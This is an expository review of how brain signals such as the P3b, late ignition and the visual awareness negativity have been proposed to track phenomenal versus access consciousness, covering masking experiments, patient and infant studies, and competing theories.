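# Brain Signals Proposed to Separate Phenomenal from Access Consciousness: The P3b, Late Ignition and Their Rivals

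## Two senses of consciousness and how brain signals are matched to them

When a person looks at a face, the brain responds in stages over roughly half a second. Activity begins in visual cortex at the back of the head, moves forward, and under some conditions spreads across much of the cortex. People are conscious of only some of the things that set off such activity, and neuroscientists want to know which part of the response accompanies the experience. A distinction from philosophy has complicated this question since the 1990s. The word "consciousness" may cover two things, having an experience and being able to use what one experiences, for instance to talk about it. Some researchers have proposed that an early wave over visual cortex marks the experience and a later, more widespread wave marks the ability to use it. Others doubt that any known signal marks either one.

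### Experience and access

The philosopher Ned Block drew the distinction in its current form in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), where he called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and separated two of its parts. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, what it is like to see red or to have a toothache. Block offers no non-circular definition of it and thinks that one can only point to it with synonyms and examples. He defines a state as access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Speech is the least important of the three, since Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, but it is often the best practical guide to access consciousness, and most experiments on people depend on it.

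Block gives the example of being deep in conversation and realising at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his reading, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, and only at noon did you also become access-conscious of it.

Block's example of the reverse case, access without phenomenal consciousness, was hypothetical. People with blindsight, which follows damage to primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they can guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to make such guesses unprompted, so that the knowledge simply comes to mind. That patient would have access to the content with no visual experience of it. Block knew of no real person who could do this.

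The two cases show at most that the concepts differ, not that the brain has two mechanisms. Block (1996) made this point in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, noting that the concepts of water and H2O differ even though they refer to a single thing.

Block uses "poised" to describe a disposition, as Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise*. Content is accessible if the person could use it, and accessed once it has entered reasoning, memory or speech. The drill was arguably accessible before noon, because the person hearing it would have answered straight away if a friend had asked "what's that noise?" If so, the example is a case of experience without actual access, and it leaves open whether an experience can be inaccessible. Block accepted a similar limit on his own evidence in a comment on the blog post *Cognitive Access* (2011), where he said that the evidence bears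 on consciousness without actual access, not on consciousness without accessibility.

According to *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues sort information in the brain along similar lines. Some of it can never become conscious, some could if attention amplified it, and only one selected item at a time does become conscious. The difference between accessible and accessed information matters for brain recordings because a burst of activity lasting a fraction of a second could mark when the brain accesses a content, while information that is merely accessible need not produce any event.

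### The seen-unseen contrast

Francis Crick and Christof Koch called in 1990 for a search for the neural correlates of consciousness, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) note in *Consciousness science* that the search continues. Koch later defined a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) as the "minimal set of neural events jointly sufficient for a specific conscious experience". "Specific" limits the search to particular contents, such as seeing a face, and leaves aside what makes a person awake instead of comatose. "Sufficient" means sufficient when the enabling conditions are in place. Block notes in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* that nobody thinks the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces, would have the experience of seeing a face if it were kept alive in a bottle.

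The standard way to look for an NCC is to hold the stimulus constant and let awareness vary, a method the psychologist Bernard Baars named contrastive analysis. An experimenter might flash a digit for 16 milliseconds (ms), follow it with a pattern that interferes with seeing it, and adjust the timing until the participant reports the digit on about half the trials. The experimenter then averages the brain activity separately for seen and unseen trials and subtracts the unseen average from the seen one. The eye receives the same light on every trial, so whatever the brain does with a digit regardless of awareness should cancel out. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture from his 2025–2026 course at the Collège de France, Dehaene adds that participants give an answer on both kinds of trial, so the decision and the movement are usually well matched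 too.

The instrument limits what the subtraction can reveal. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp and tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. But the skull spreads the currents, so a wave that is largest over the parietal scalp (the upper back of the head) may not come from the cortex directly beneath. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same kind of currents with equally fine timing. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so sources near the surface are easier to locate, but deep ones remain difficult.

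Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity to within a few millimetres. But it tracks blood oxygen, which peaks about five seconds after neurons fire, so it is little use for telling an event at 200 ms from one at 400 ms. Electrodes inside the skull measure both timing and location well. Surgeons implant them in people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, so samples are small and the placement of the electrodes depends on medical need.

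Much of the evidence comes from EEG, where the response to a single flash is usually hidden by the brain's other activity. Averaging the recordings from many trials recovers the response, and the averaged trace is called the event-related potential (ERP). Suppose that every flash evokes the same response s(t), where t is the time since the flash, and that unrelated activity adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging N trials leaves s(t) unchanged but reduces the noise to σ/√N. With 10 microvolts of noise and 100 trials, about 1 microvolt of noise remains. Subtracting one such average from another raises the noise to about 1.4 microvolts, and averaging over participants lowers it again.

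Averaging can also hide differences between trials. If an 8-microvolt response occurs on half the trials and is absent from the rest, the ERP shows 4 microvolts, as it would if every trial had produced a 4-microvolt response. If the timing of a response varies from trial to trial, the average is lower and broader than the individual responses. An ERP alone therefore cannot establish that a brain event is all-or-none, which is a claim of one of the two main theories in this field.

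### The signals and the two theories

The visual awareness negativity (VAN) is a difference between two ERPs. Over the back of the head, the average response to seen stimuli is more negative than the average response to unseen ones.

Psychologists were studying the P3b, a positive brain wave, in the 1960s, long before anyone proposed it as a sign of consciousness. In a typical task, a participant watches a stream of letters, mostly S, and presses a button for the occasional T. The T evokes a large P3b. A rare D that requires no response evokes little or none, although the participant can see it clearly. Researchers therefore had reason from the start to suspect that the P3b depends on task relevance, meaning whether the participant has to do something with the stimulus.

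Ignition is a hypothesised brain event in which activity across distant areas rises suddenly and sustains itself once a stimulus passes a threshold. The P3b was long the favoured scalp marker of this event.

| Signal | Time after the stimulus | Place | What its proponents take it to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN | Starts at about 100 to 200 ms | Posterior scalp, over visual cortex | Phenomenal consciousness |
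| P3b | About 300 to 600 ms | Largest over parietal scalp | Access consciousness |
| Ignition | Starts at about 200 to 300 ms, lasts at least 100 to 200 ms | Prefrontal and parietal cortex, linked with sensory areas | Access consciousness |

The last column depends heavily on theory. The idea of ignition comes from global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed from an earlier idea by Baars. According to GNWT, many specialised processors work unconsciously in parallel, and a content becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections broadcasts it to the other processors. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions for this: neurons in visual cortex must represent the content explicitly, the representation must be strong and lasting enough to reach a network that includes parietal and prefrontal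 cortex, and the whole assembly must ignite.

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) was proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme. In vision, a feedforward sweep carries signals from lower to higher visual areas, and the higher areas then send signals back. According to RPT, this feedback within sensory cortex is enough for experience, and its spread to areas such as prefrontal cortex adds access.

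Lamme bases part of his case on masking. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* describes how a second stimulus, presented about 40 ms after the first, leaves the first one's feedforward sweep intact but suppresses the feedback, and the person does not consciously see the first stimulus. This is evidence that feedback is necessary for conscious vision. Researchers dispute whether local feedback is also sufficient, as *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?* shows, and masking cannot settle that question.

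GNWT's proponents reject the idea of a phenomenal consciousness separate from access, though their earlier statements were weaker. In 2004 Dehaene and Changeux only limited their work to conscious access, as a problem that experiments could tackle. In 2007 Sid Kouider and colleagues, in a passage that Block quotes, called the distinction "largely speculative" and perhaps beyond the reach of science. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, now describe GNWT as equating phenomenal consciousness with access. RPT's defenders accept the distinction, and even allow that a person can have an experience while firmly denying it.

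Two researchers can therefore agree about every recording and still disagree about what it means. A defender of RPT can take an early wave over visual cortex as roughly the signal to expect from experience, and assign the P3b to access. A defender of GNWT can call the early wave unconscious preparation and the late event consciousness, and hold that no further experience remains to be explained. These labels have also changed over time. Dehaene now regards the P3b as a good marker of conscious processing but no longer as the minimal activity that goes with conscious access, though he still gives ignition that role.

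### Before, during and after

There is a difficulty with the seen-unseen contrast that arises whichever theory one holds. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, argued that the subtraction does not isolate the NCC, because seen and unseen trials differ in more than the experience. In rough form:

seen − unseen = prerequisites + NCC proper + consequences

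Prerequisites are processes that affect whether a stimulus reaches awareness but are not part of the experience. Some begin before the stimulus appears. For example, a magnetic pulse to visual cortex can make a person see a brief flash of light. In one experiment cited by Aru and colleagues, the chance of seeing a flash differed by 15% between opposite phases of the brain's alpha rhythm, which cycles about ten times per second. The phase before the pulse predicts the experience but cannot be the experience, because it occurs before the pulse. Attention can also be a prerequisite.

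Consequences are brain activity that occurs because the person has seen something. The best example is the activity of certain neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region needed for forming memories. Patients who have lost this region still have experiences from moment to moment but fail to remember them. Yet subtracting unseen trials from seen ones would make these neurons ideal candidates for the NCC, because they fire when a person recognises a picture and stay silent when it goes unseen, so reliably that their firing alone can be used to sort the trials into seen and unseen. They respond at about 300 ms, well inside the period in which researchers look for the NCC, so timing alone cannot distinguish consequences from the NCC.

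A 2011 experiment by Lucia Melloni, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues applies the argument to ERPs. Participants rated the visibility of a stimulus in visual noise, sometimes expecting a particular stimulus and sometimes not. A difference between seen and unseen trials at about 100 ms appeared only when participants had no expectation, which suggests that it reflects a prerequisite for conscious perception. A late positive difference resembling the P3b appeared only when they had to encode the target in working memory. It vanished when they already held the target in mind, although they saw it just as consciously. The most consistent difference came at about 200 ms, over the back of the head. Aru and colleagues concluded only that late waves might reflect consequences of conscious perception under certain conditions. They also noted that expectation shifted the timing of the signals,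 so the NCC may have no fixed latency.

*The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) independently proposed much the same division. To apply it, Aru and colleagues suggested bringing a stimulus into awareness by different routes, such as attention in one condition and expectation in another, and keeping only the activity common to both. They also suggested disrupting a candidate area with magnetic stimulation. If experience survives but some other aspect of behaviour changes, which shows that the stimulation worked, the area's activity is probably a consequence of experience. They doubted that any single experiment could separate all three parts of the division.

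In most experiments, the report is the easiest consequence to remove. A participant who must say whether a digit appeared has to hold it in mind, judge it and choose an answer. As Dehaene points out, the button presses on seen and unseen trials may match. But participants have a digit to hold in mind and judge only on seen trials, so comparing the two kinds of trial does not cancel out that work. In *No-Report Paradigms*, Tsuchiya, Wilke and colleagues (2015) argued that decades of requiring reports had biased the search for the NCC, and argued for designs in which people perceive a stimulus without having to report it at the time.

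One common type of no-report paradigm replaces the report with a bodily sign. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different image and perception switches between them. Reflexive eye movements and pupil size can show which image the person currently sees. Another common type gives participants an unrelated task and asks about the critical stimuli only afterwards, on rare trials or in a separate block. Both types still depend on some reports, if only to establish that the eye movements follow the experience or that people usually see the stimulus.

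Removing the report doesn't exclude brain activity that is a prerequisite for consciousness, and participants may still think about what they see without being asked. It also doesn't remove access in Block's sense, because a face that a participant sees clearly is still available to report, even if there is no need to mention it. If a signal persists in a no-report paradigm, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on reporting, but the signal could still belong to either kind of consciousness.

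## Masked digits and the case for a late signal of access

The case for a late signal of access rests largely on experiments in which people reported on every trial. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, made a digit easier to see in small steps and looked for a brain wave that changed in the same way as the reports. Many earlier experiments had compared only a heavily masked stimulus with a clearly visible one, so they could not show whether a wave grew gradually with visibility or jumped once people began to see the stimulus.

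### Varying the delay

A digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 ms at one of four positions near the centre of the screen. Four letters then appeared around that position for 250 ms as a mask. The letters did not touch the digit, but they made it invisible when they came soon enough. The mask appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms after the digit appeared, with the delays in random order. Twelve people each completed 592 trials, of which 80 had a mask but no digit.

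About 800 ms later, participants had to choose whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5. They then rated how visible it had been by moving a cursor along a 21-position bar from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". They mostly used the two ends of the bar. Few ratings fell around a quarter of the way along, so Del Cul and colleagues counted everything above that point as seen. By this criterion, participants saw a digit on 97.4% of trials at the longest delay and on 0.3% of trials that had no digit.

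The proportion of seen trials followed an S-shaped curve, with most of the rise between delays of 33 and 66 ms. The curve's midpoint averaged 43.9 ms, similar to the midpoint of 40.8 ms for accuracy on the number task. But at delays of 50 and 66 ms, people did better than chance at comparing the digit with 5 even on trials where they rated it as unseen.

The mask evokes its own brain waves, which overlap with those from the digit, so the experimenters subtracted the response to the mask alone. The earliest waves that remained, at about 100 and 167 ms, barely changed with the delay. Two other waves, one starting at about 115 ms and one peaking at about 227 ms, grew with the delay. They grew fastest at delays between 16 and 50 ms and then levelled off, with no jump at the visibility threshold. The wave at 227 ms, called the N2 in the paper, began at a fixed time after the digit and ended at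 a roughly fixed time after the mask, as if the mask had cut it short.

The P3, a positive wave at about 370 ms, grew more as the delay rose from 33 to 66 ms than in the steps just before and just after combined. The reports showed the same pattern, but no earlier wave did. The recordings for the different delays separated sharply at about 270 to 300 ms. Researchers in the later debate treat this P3 as a P3b.

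Changing the delay also changes what reaches the eye, so Del Cul and colleagues made a second comparison using only trials with a 50 ms delay. Three participants had too few seen or unseen trials to include. In the other nine, seen and unseen trials produced the same activity until about 270 ms, and the P3 was the only wave that differed significantly.

The lack of an earlier difference is weak evidence, because a sample of nine can easily miss a small effect. This matters because the N2 occurs at about the time and place where other researchers find the VAN. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged that a more sensitive method might reveal an earlier event. They also called the statistics for the P3 itself weak, though two separate analyses pointed to it and their theory had predicted it.

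As with any ERP, these averages cannot show that the P3 is all-or-none on single trials. On each trial, it could grow steeply but continuously around the threshold. In his 2026 lecture *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, Dehaene therefore calls average activity a poor sign of a split into two outcomes. Compared with trials that had no digit, unseen digits at the 50 ms delay also evoked a small P3.

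### Other ways to miss a stimulus

If the late wave marks access, it should track whether a stimulus is seen, whatever method is used to hide it. One alternative to masking is the attentional blink. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* explains that people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream if it comes 200 to 500 ms after the first. The second target may be perfectly visible to someone who ignores the first.

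Del Cul and colleagues compare their experiment with one from 2005 in which Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene used words as the second target. The word came either 258 ms after the first target, during the attentional blink, or 688 ms after it, when the blink was over. The earliest visual waves still occurred when people missed the word. Brain responses to seen and missed words began to differ between 170 and 300 ms, and from about 270 ms activity spread widely across frontal, parietal and temporal areas only when people saw the word. The timing of this late spread agrees with the masking result, but because the responses began to differ earlier, a signal of experience could still occur before 270 ms.

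Del Cul and colleagues also cite an experiment by van Aalderen and colleagues. With the type of mask used there, people saw the target well at short and long delays and poorly in between. MEG activity between 290 and 390 ms followed the same U-shaped curve, whereas a signal that depended only on the delay would have risen or fallen steadily.

Another possible confound is success at the task, since people usually perform better on what they see. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* reports an experiment that compared seen and unseen targets on trials where participants picked the target's location correctly, as people with blindsight can do without seeing it. EEG and MEG carried considerable information about the location even on the unseen trials. From about 270 ms, however, upper parietal and frontal areas carried information that was present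 only when people saw the target. Accuracy therefore can't explain the late difference, although participants still had to rate visibility.

### How ignition could work

GNWT explains the sudden late change by feedback among neurons with long-range connections. Weak activity in this network dies away, but once activity is strong enough the neurons excite one another and keep it going. A single equation, far simpler than the theory's own simulations, shows the principle:

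dx/dt = −x + I + w·H(x − θ)

Here x is the activity of the network, I is the input from sensory areas, and w is the strength of the network's self-excitation. The term −x makes activity decay. H is a switch that equals 0 when x is below the threshold θ and 1 when x is above it. Suppose w = 1, θ = 0.5 and the network starts at rest, with x = 0.

With an input of 0.4, activity below the threshold follows dx/dt = −x + 0.4. It rises until decay balances the input at 0.4, so it never reaches the threshold. When the input stops, activity returns to 0.

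With an input of 0.6, activity rises towards 0.6 and crosses the threshold of 0.5 on the way. Self-excitation then switches on, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + 1.6, and activity settles at 1.6. Raising the input from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore quadruples the activity, from 0.4 to 1.6. If the input now stops, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + 1, and activity falls only to 1. Since 1 is above the threshold, the network stays active without input.

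The model can also imitate masking if the mask cuts the input short. An input of 0.6 takes ln 6, or about 1.8 units of time, to push activity over the threshold. If the mask stops the input after 1 unit, activity reaches only 0.38 and then fades. If the input lasts for 2 units, the network ignites. Below the threshold, activity grows smoothly with the duration of the input, but whether it later ignites the network or fades depends on whether it crossed the threshold. This resembles the contrast between the earlier waves and the P3 in the digit experiment.

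Noise explains why a person sees the same stimulus on some trials and misses it on others. Suppose that a stimulus provides an average input of 0.5, but random variation makes it 0.4 on half the trials and 0.6 on the rest. At 0.4 the network fails to ignite and its activity settles at 0.4, while at 0.6 it ignites and its activity settles at 1.6. The average activity across trials is 1.0, although activity does not settle at that level on any single trial.

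More realistically, the input might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of ignition is then about 16% for an average input of 0.4, 50% for 0.5 and 84% for 0.6. These points lie on an S-shaped curve like the one for the reports, even though each trial ends in one of two distinct states.

The network's starting activity also affects where it settles. With an input of 0.4, a network that starts above 0.5 settles at 1.4 instead of 0.4. With no input, a random fluctuation above 0.5 is enough to leave the network active at 1, which would correspond to seeing something that isn't there. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* reports a similar sensitivity in recordings from people. Small variations in brain activity before a stimulus made little difference, but large ones could switch a trial from the path typical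 of seen stimuli to that of unseen ones.

Dehaene describes a related monkey experiment that van Vugt and colleagues published in 2018. The monkeys looked towards a faint flash if they saw it and towards a separate dot if they did not. Higher firing before the flash was due made them more likely to report one, even on trials without a flash. On these false alarms, average activity in prefrontal cortex seemed to climb gradually. In the researchers' model, ignition was sudden on each trial but began at different times, so averaging across trials made it look gradual.

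The equation leaves out whatever ends an ignition, so its active state would last forever. GNWT describes ignition as a temporary burst. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* explains that in GNWT simulations, a subset of neurons carries the content while inhibition silences the rest. This inhibition prevents several contents from igniting at once. In 2025, Klatzmann and colleagues built a much more detailed model using the measured connections of the monkey brain, and it also produced a split between two outcomes.

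Real brains don't separate seen from unseen trials quite so cleanly. In an MEG experiment by King and colleagues that Dehaene describes, people judged the orientation of a faint striped pattern. A decoder (a program trained to tell from brain activity whether a pattern had appeared) worked on both seen and unseen trials. The researchers trained the decoder at one moment and applied it at others to test how long a pattern of activity lasted. The decoder kept working for about 447 ms on seen trials and 288 ms on unseen ones. Unseen stimuli passed through nearly all the same stages, but more weakly and briefly. Dehaene now says that the all-or-none separation holds "only in first approximation" and describes ignition as a fast divergence between two paths.

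### Why the P3b seemed to fit

GNWT led to four predictions for the digit experiment. The earliest visual activity should be almost the same whether or not people see the digit. As the mask weakens, activity should reach further into the higher visual areas and parietal cortex. At a late stage, activity should either surge or fade, depending on whether it crosses a threshold. The surge should happen at the same time in prefrontal, parietal and visual areas, giving the visual areas a second peak.

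Del Cul and colleagues considered all four confirmed. The fourth best distinguishes GNWT from RPT, because RPT places experience in feedback within sensory cortex. It is also the hardest to test with scalp electrodes, because many different patterns of brain activity could produce the same voltages. The researchers used a computer model of the cortex to estimate which areas were active. They estimated that the late activity was in frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres, regardless of which side the digit had appeared on.

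Recordings from inside the skull gave some support for a change of this kind. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* compared masked and visible words in ten patients and reported that masked words still activated several areas, mostly before 300 ms, but without coordinated activity over long distances.

The P3b was an attractive scalp sign of ignition because it came at the right time, changed abruptly with visibility and seemed to have widespread sources. It also appears for stimuli in different senses, as expected if they all enter the same workspace. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes a proposal that could explain the P3b's positive polarity, in which the slow positive shift reflects net inhibition across the cortex as the workspace suppresses neurons not involved in the current content.

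These features also fit the idea that the P3b comes from comparing a seen digit with 5 and rating it. Del Cul and colleagues recognised that an experiment without overt report might reveal conscious perception without the full late response. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* later found no P300, the broader family of waves that includes the P3b, when people heard sounds and did not have to decide anything about them. It notes that this went against GNWT's earlier proposal. Dehaene now expects ignition whenever a person consciously perceives something, and expects it to last longer when a task requires further processing.

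### Testing patients who cannot report

A reliable brain sign of access would be most useful for people who can't speak or move. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues published an auditory test for this purpose, the local-global test. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues later used it on a larger group of patients (*Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, 2012).

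Each trial consists of five short sounds, 150 ms apart. In one type of block, 80% of the trials have five identical sounds (AAAAA) and 20% end with a different one (AAAAB). The odd final sound breaks a local pattern within the trial, and the rare sequence breaks a global pattern across trials. Another type of block reverses the proportions, so AAAAB is the usual sequence and AAAAA breaks only the global pattern. Each block starts with 20 to 30 repetitions of the usual sequence, and the experimenters ask the patient to count the rare sequences silently.

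The odd final sound evokes a mismatch negativity, an early response from auditory cortex. This response occurs even when people attend to something else, and it has been found in comatose patients. The rare sequence evokes a late response called the global effect, which includes a P3b. In the 2009 study, the global effect disappeared when a visual task absorbed people's attention, and those people could not report the global pattern afterwards. *Electrophysiological evidence of preserved hearing at the end of life* notes that all 11 healthy participants who counted the rare sequences showed the effect.

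The 2009 study also tested eight patients. Four were in a vegetative state, awake at times but showing no purposeful behaviour. The other four were minimally conscious, with limited signs of awareness such as following an object with their eyes. Three of the minimally conscious patients showed the global effect, and none of the vegetative patients did.

Faugeras and colleagues obtained 65 usable recordings from 49 patients, some of whom they tested more than once. They discarded about a third of their original recordings, mostly because of poor signal quality.

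| Group | Recordings with the early local response | Recordings with the late global effect |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Conscious patients | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 9 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Vegetative patients | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Across the two patient groups with signs of consciousness, the test was positive in 11 of 41 recordings, a sensitivity of 26.8%. It was negative in 22 of the 24 vegetative recordings, a specificity of 91.7%. Both vegetative patients with a global effect showed clear signs of consciousness within four days, and Faugeras and colleagues suspect they were already conscious during the test. Their quick recovery makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

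The sensitivity is low because, to show the effect, patients must hear the sounds, understand and remember the instructions, stay awake, keep each sequence in working memory and notice the longer pattern. Someone could hear every tone and still fail at another step. Even healthy people sometimes lack a detectable response. *Electrophysiological evidence of preserved hearing at the end of life* reports a P3b in 88 to 94% of its controls.

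Pupil measurements support the same conclusion. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* reports that, among healthy people who listened without instructions to count, only those who consciously discovered the global rule showed a larger pupil response to the rare sequences. The others were conscious and attending to the sounds, so a missing global effect tells doctors little about whether a patient hears the sounds consciously, or even whether the individual tones are available for report.

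Evidence of a global effect is also not necessarily evidence of a P3b. For individual patients, Faugeras and colleagues accepted any sufficiently strong late difference at ten or more electrodes, even if it lacked the P3b's usual distribution over the scalp. When they tested for a P3b in the conscious patients as a group, they found no significant one.

Researchers also dispute what a positive result means. Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015) challenged the assumption that detecting global violations implies consciousness. They tested 24 patients in coma after their brains were deprived of oxygen and found a global effect in 10, five of whom were sedated, according to *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*. That review suggests that earlier testing, different sounds or different statistical methods might explain the disagreement with previous studies.

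Researchers cannot check the test against a certain diagnosis, because none exists. *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* estimates that around 15% of patients whom experts diagnose as vegetative have brain activity that suggests some consciousness. A positive result in a patient diagnosed as vegetative may therefore mean that either the diagnosis or the test is wrong. *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, a 2026 review, treats a repeatable late response as possible evidence of preserved higher processing but advises caution in interpreting its absence.

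### The late response in infants

Infants can't follow an instruction to count, so Sid Kouider and colleagues used masked faces instead in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013). The faces lasted from 17 to 250 ms. Dehaene explains that separate behavioural evidence suggested infants turn towards such a face only if it lasts about 100 ms or more. Early brain activity increased steadily with the face's duration, while a late slow wave changed abruptly around the expected threshold. In five-month-olds this wave was weak and started at about 900 ms. In older infants it was more sustained and started at about 750 ms.

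Dehaene takes the abrupt change in the infants' brain response as a sign of conscious perception, about three times slower than in adults. His interpretation depends on the shape of the curve, because the wave comes far too late to be an ordinary P3b and infants can't say what they see. When an infant turns towards a face, this shows that what it sees can guide its behaviour, but that is evidence of access in Block's sense only if the behaviour is under rational control and not a reflex.

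Lamme, the proponent of RPT, interpreted the result in a way that preserves the distinction between experience and access. In *The Scientist*'s *Visual Consciousness Emerges*, he said that infants can see a face from their first day and that, if the new findings were correct, they also had "some sense of knowing that they see a face".

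## The early negative wave as a candidate for experience itself

Lamme interprets the infant result as linking the late wave to knowing that one sees, so seeing itself would correspond to some earlier event. In adults, the leading candidate for that event is the VAN, a difference in the signal over the back of the head, which is more negative on seen trials than on unseen ones. Its main advocates are the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo of the University of Turku.

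*Event-related brain potential correlates of visual awareness* (Koivisto and Revonsuo, 2010) reviewed 39 studies and found three candidate correlates of seeing. One was a larger P1, a positive wave at about 100 ms. The others were the VAN and the late positivity (LP), the difference between seen and unseen trials in the P3b's time range. *Tracking the processes behind conscious perception* (Railo, Koivisto and Revonsuo, 2011) argued against the P1. Attention and arousal both enlarge it, and several experiments found no link between it and awareness. In one experiment that did find a link, the P1 was absent when people failed to see the stimulus, which suggests that they had not attended to it.

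Railo and colleagues assigned the two remaining waves to different kinds of consciousness. In their account, the VAN reflects the processes behind phenomenal consciousness, which they describe as "immediate, fleeting, nonverbal subjective experiences". Selective attention then picks out some of these contents for reflective consciousness, where a person can name them, manipulate them in working memory and report them. They call the late positivity "a sign of post-phenomenal cognitive processes" such as these. Reflective consciousness is close to access consciousness, but the emphasis is on contents a person is actually using, whereas Block requires only that they be poised for use.

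Revonsuo and Koivisto (2010), in *Electrophysiological evidence for phenomenal consciousness*, presented the VAN as support for Lamme's theory, since its timing and position on the scalp fit feedback within visual cortex. Lamme's own argument starts from the difficulty of telling who has an experience. *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (Lamme, 2006) discusses patients whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Such a patient denies seeing an object on the left but can often draw it with the left hand. Whether one concludes that the patient saw the object depends on whether one trusts the speech or the drawing, and the behaviour doesn't settle which to trust. Lamme therefore wants evidence about the brain to count alongside behaviour. He argues that if feedback in visual cortex is what separates conscious from unconscious vision in the clear cases, it should count as experience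 in the disputed ones too, even when the person denies seeing anything.

### Two correlates or one

Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, made a similar proposal, naming brain areas rather than an ERP. He defines the phenomenal NCC as the "minimal neural basis of the content of an experience", such as whatever differs in the brain between seeing red and seeing green. The access NCC is the neural basis of sending a content to the global workspace. For the experience of motion, his candidate for the phenomenal NCC is feedback activity in and around MT/V5, a visual area that responds to movement. His candidate for the access NCC is the activation of frontal and parietal areas by visual cortex.

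Some evidence for feedback comes from magnetic stimulation. A pulse over MT/V5 makes people see moving flashes. When Pascual-Leone and Walsh added a pulse over primary visual cortex 5 to 45 ms later, people saw mostly stationary flashes. That delay matches the time signals take to travel back from MT/V5, so the second pulse probably disrupted the feedback.

Block's case for a second correlate depends on contents competing for access to the workspace. Only one content gets access at a time, but a content that loses may still sustain a feedback loop within visual cortex. If the loop is enough for experience, the person experiences that content without accessing it.

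Block cites an experiment by Supèr and colleagues as evidence that sensory activity can occur without access. Monkeys earned a reward for looking at a textured figure when one appeared and for keeping their eyes still when none did. From about 90 ms, neurons in primary visual cortex fired more to the figure than to the background. When the figure was conspicuous and figure-free trials were rare, this extra response occurred only if the monkey looked at the figure. When the researchers made the figure less conspicuous, or made the monkeys more cautious by making figure-free trials more common, the extra response was on average the same whether or not the monkey looked at the figure.

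The response disappears under anaesthesia and probably depends on feedback. Block thinks it plausibly indicates the phenomenal NCC. But an unconscious signal that feeds into the monkey's decision would show the same pattern, because a cautious animal disregards weak evidence whether or not it experiences anything. Block anticipates the objection that such activity carries only "proto-contents", which become experiences once the brain broadcasts them. He answers that no single kind of evidence, including reports, is the final authority. Physicists accept electrons that are too far away to observe because the best theory includes them, and he thinks a theory with two correlates explains the data better than a theory with one.

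Baars, whose work GNWT grew out of, and the neurologist Steven Laureys replied in *One, not two, neural correlates of consciousness* (2005). They agreed that visual experience needs visual cortex but denied that activity there is sufficient. Without parietal and prefrontal activation, they argued, activity in visual cortex does not correlate with consciousness. Some parietal neurons map the space around the body, and damage to them makes objects vanish from experience, yet stimulating them directly evokes no experience. They consider such neurons necessary for seeing but not conscious in themselves, and therefore see no need for a second kind of consciousness.

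### Measuring the wave in sight, hearing and touch

Researchers usually measure the VAN between 100 and 300 ms after the stimulus. It is called negative because the voltage is lower on seen trials than on unseen trials, though both voltages can be positive. For example, if the response at 200 ms is 3 microvolts on unseen trials and 2 on seen trials, the VAN is −1 microvolt.

The choice of electrodes matters because the VAN is largest over the hemisphere opposite the stimulus. If the difference is −1 microvolt on that side and zero on the other, averaging both sides halves it. In *Perceptual awareness negativity* (2021), Dembski, Koch and Pitts found six experiments that had failed to detect an expected VAN. Five had shown targets to one side but combined the recordings from both hemispheres. Later experiments that closely followed two of these five, but analysed the hemispheres separately,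 found a VAN.

Similar negative differences occur when people hear a faint sound or feel a faint touch. Dembski and colleagues group all three as the perceptual awareness negativity. They compiled typical values from published studies:

| | Sight (VAN) | Hearing (auditory awareness negativity) | Touch (somatosensory awareness negativity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | 170–290 ms | 130–230 ms | 125–180 ms |
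| Average peak | 230 ms | 180 ms | 140 ms |
| Largest over | Back of the head | Front and centre | Front and centre |
| Likely source | Occipital and lower temporal cortex | Auditory cortex and nearby areas | Primary and secondary touch cortex |
| Studies | 16 | 9 | 5 |

The three waves appear at different scalp positions, each where one would expect to record activity from the corresponding sensory cortex. All three are also weak or absent in people with neglect, who fail to notice things on their left after damage to the right hemisphere, and they return as the patients improve. This suggests that the waves may reflect experience, although Lamme lists neglect among the conditions that may impair attention rather than experience.

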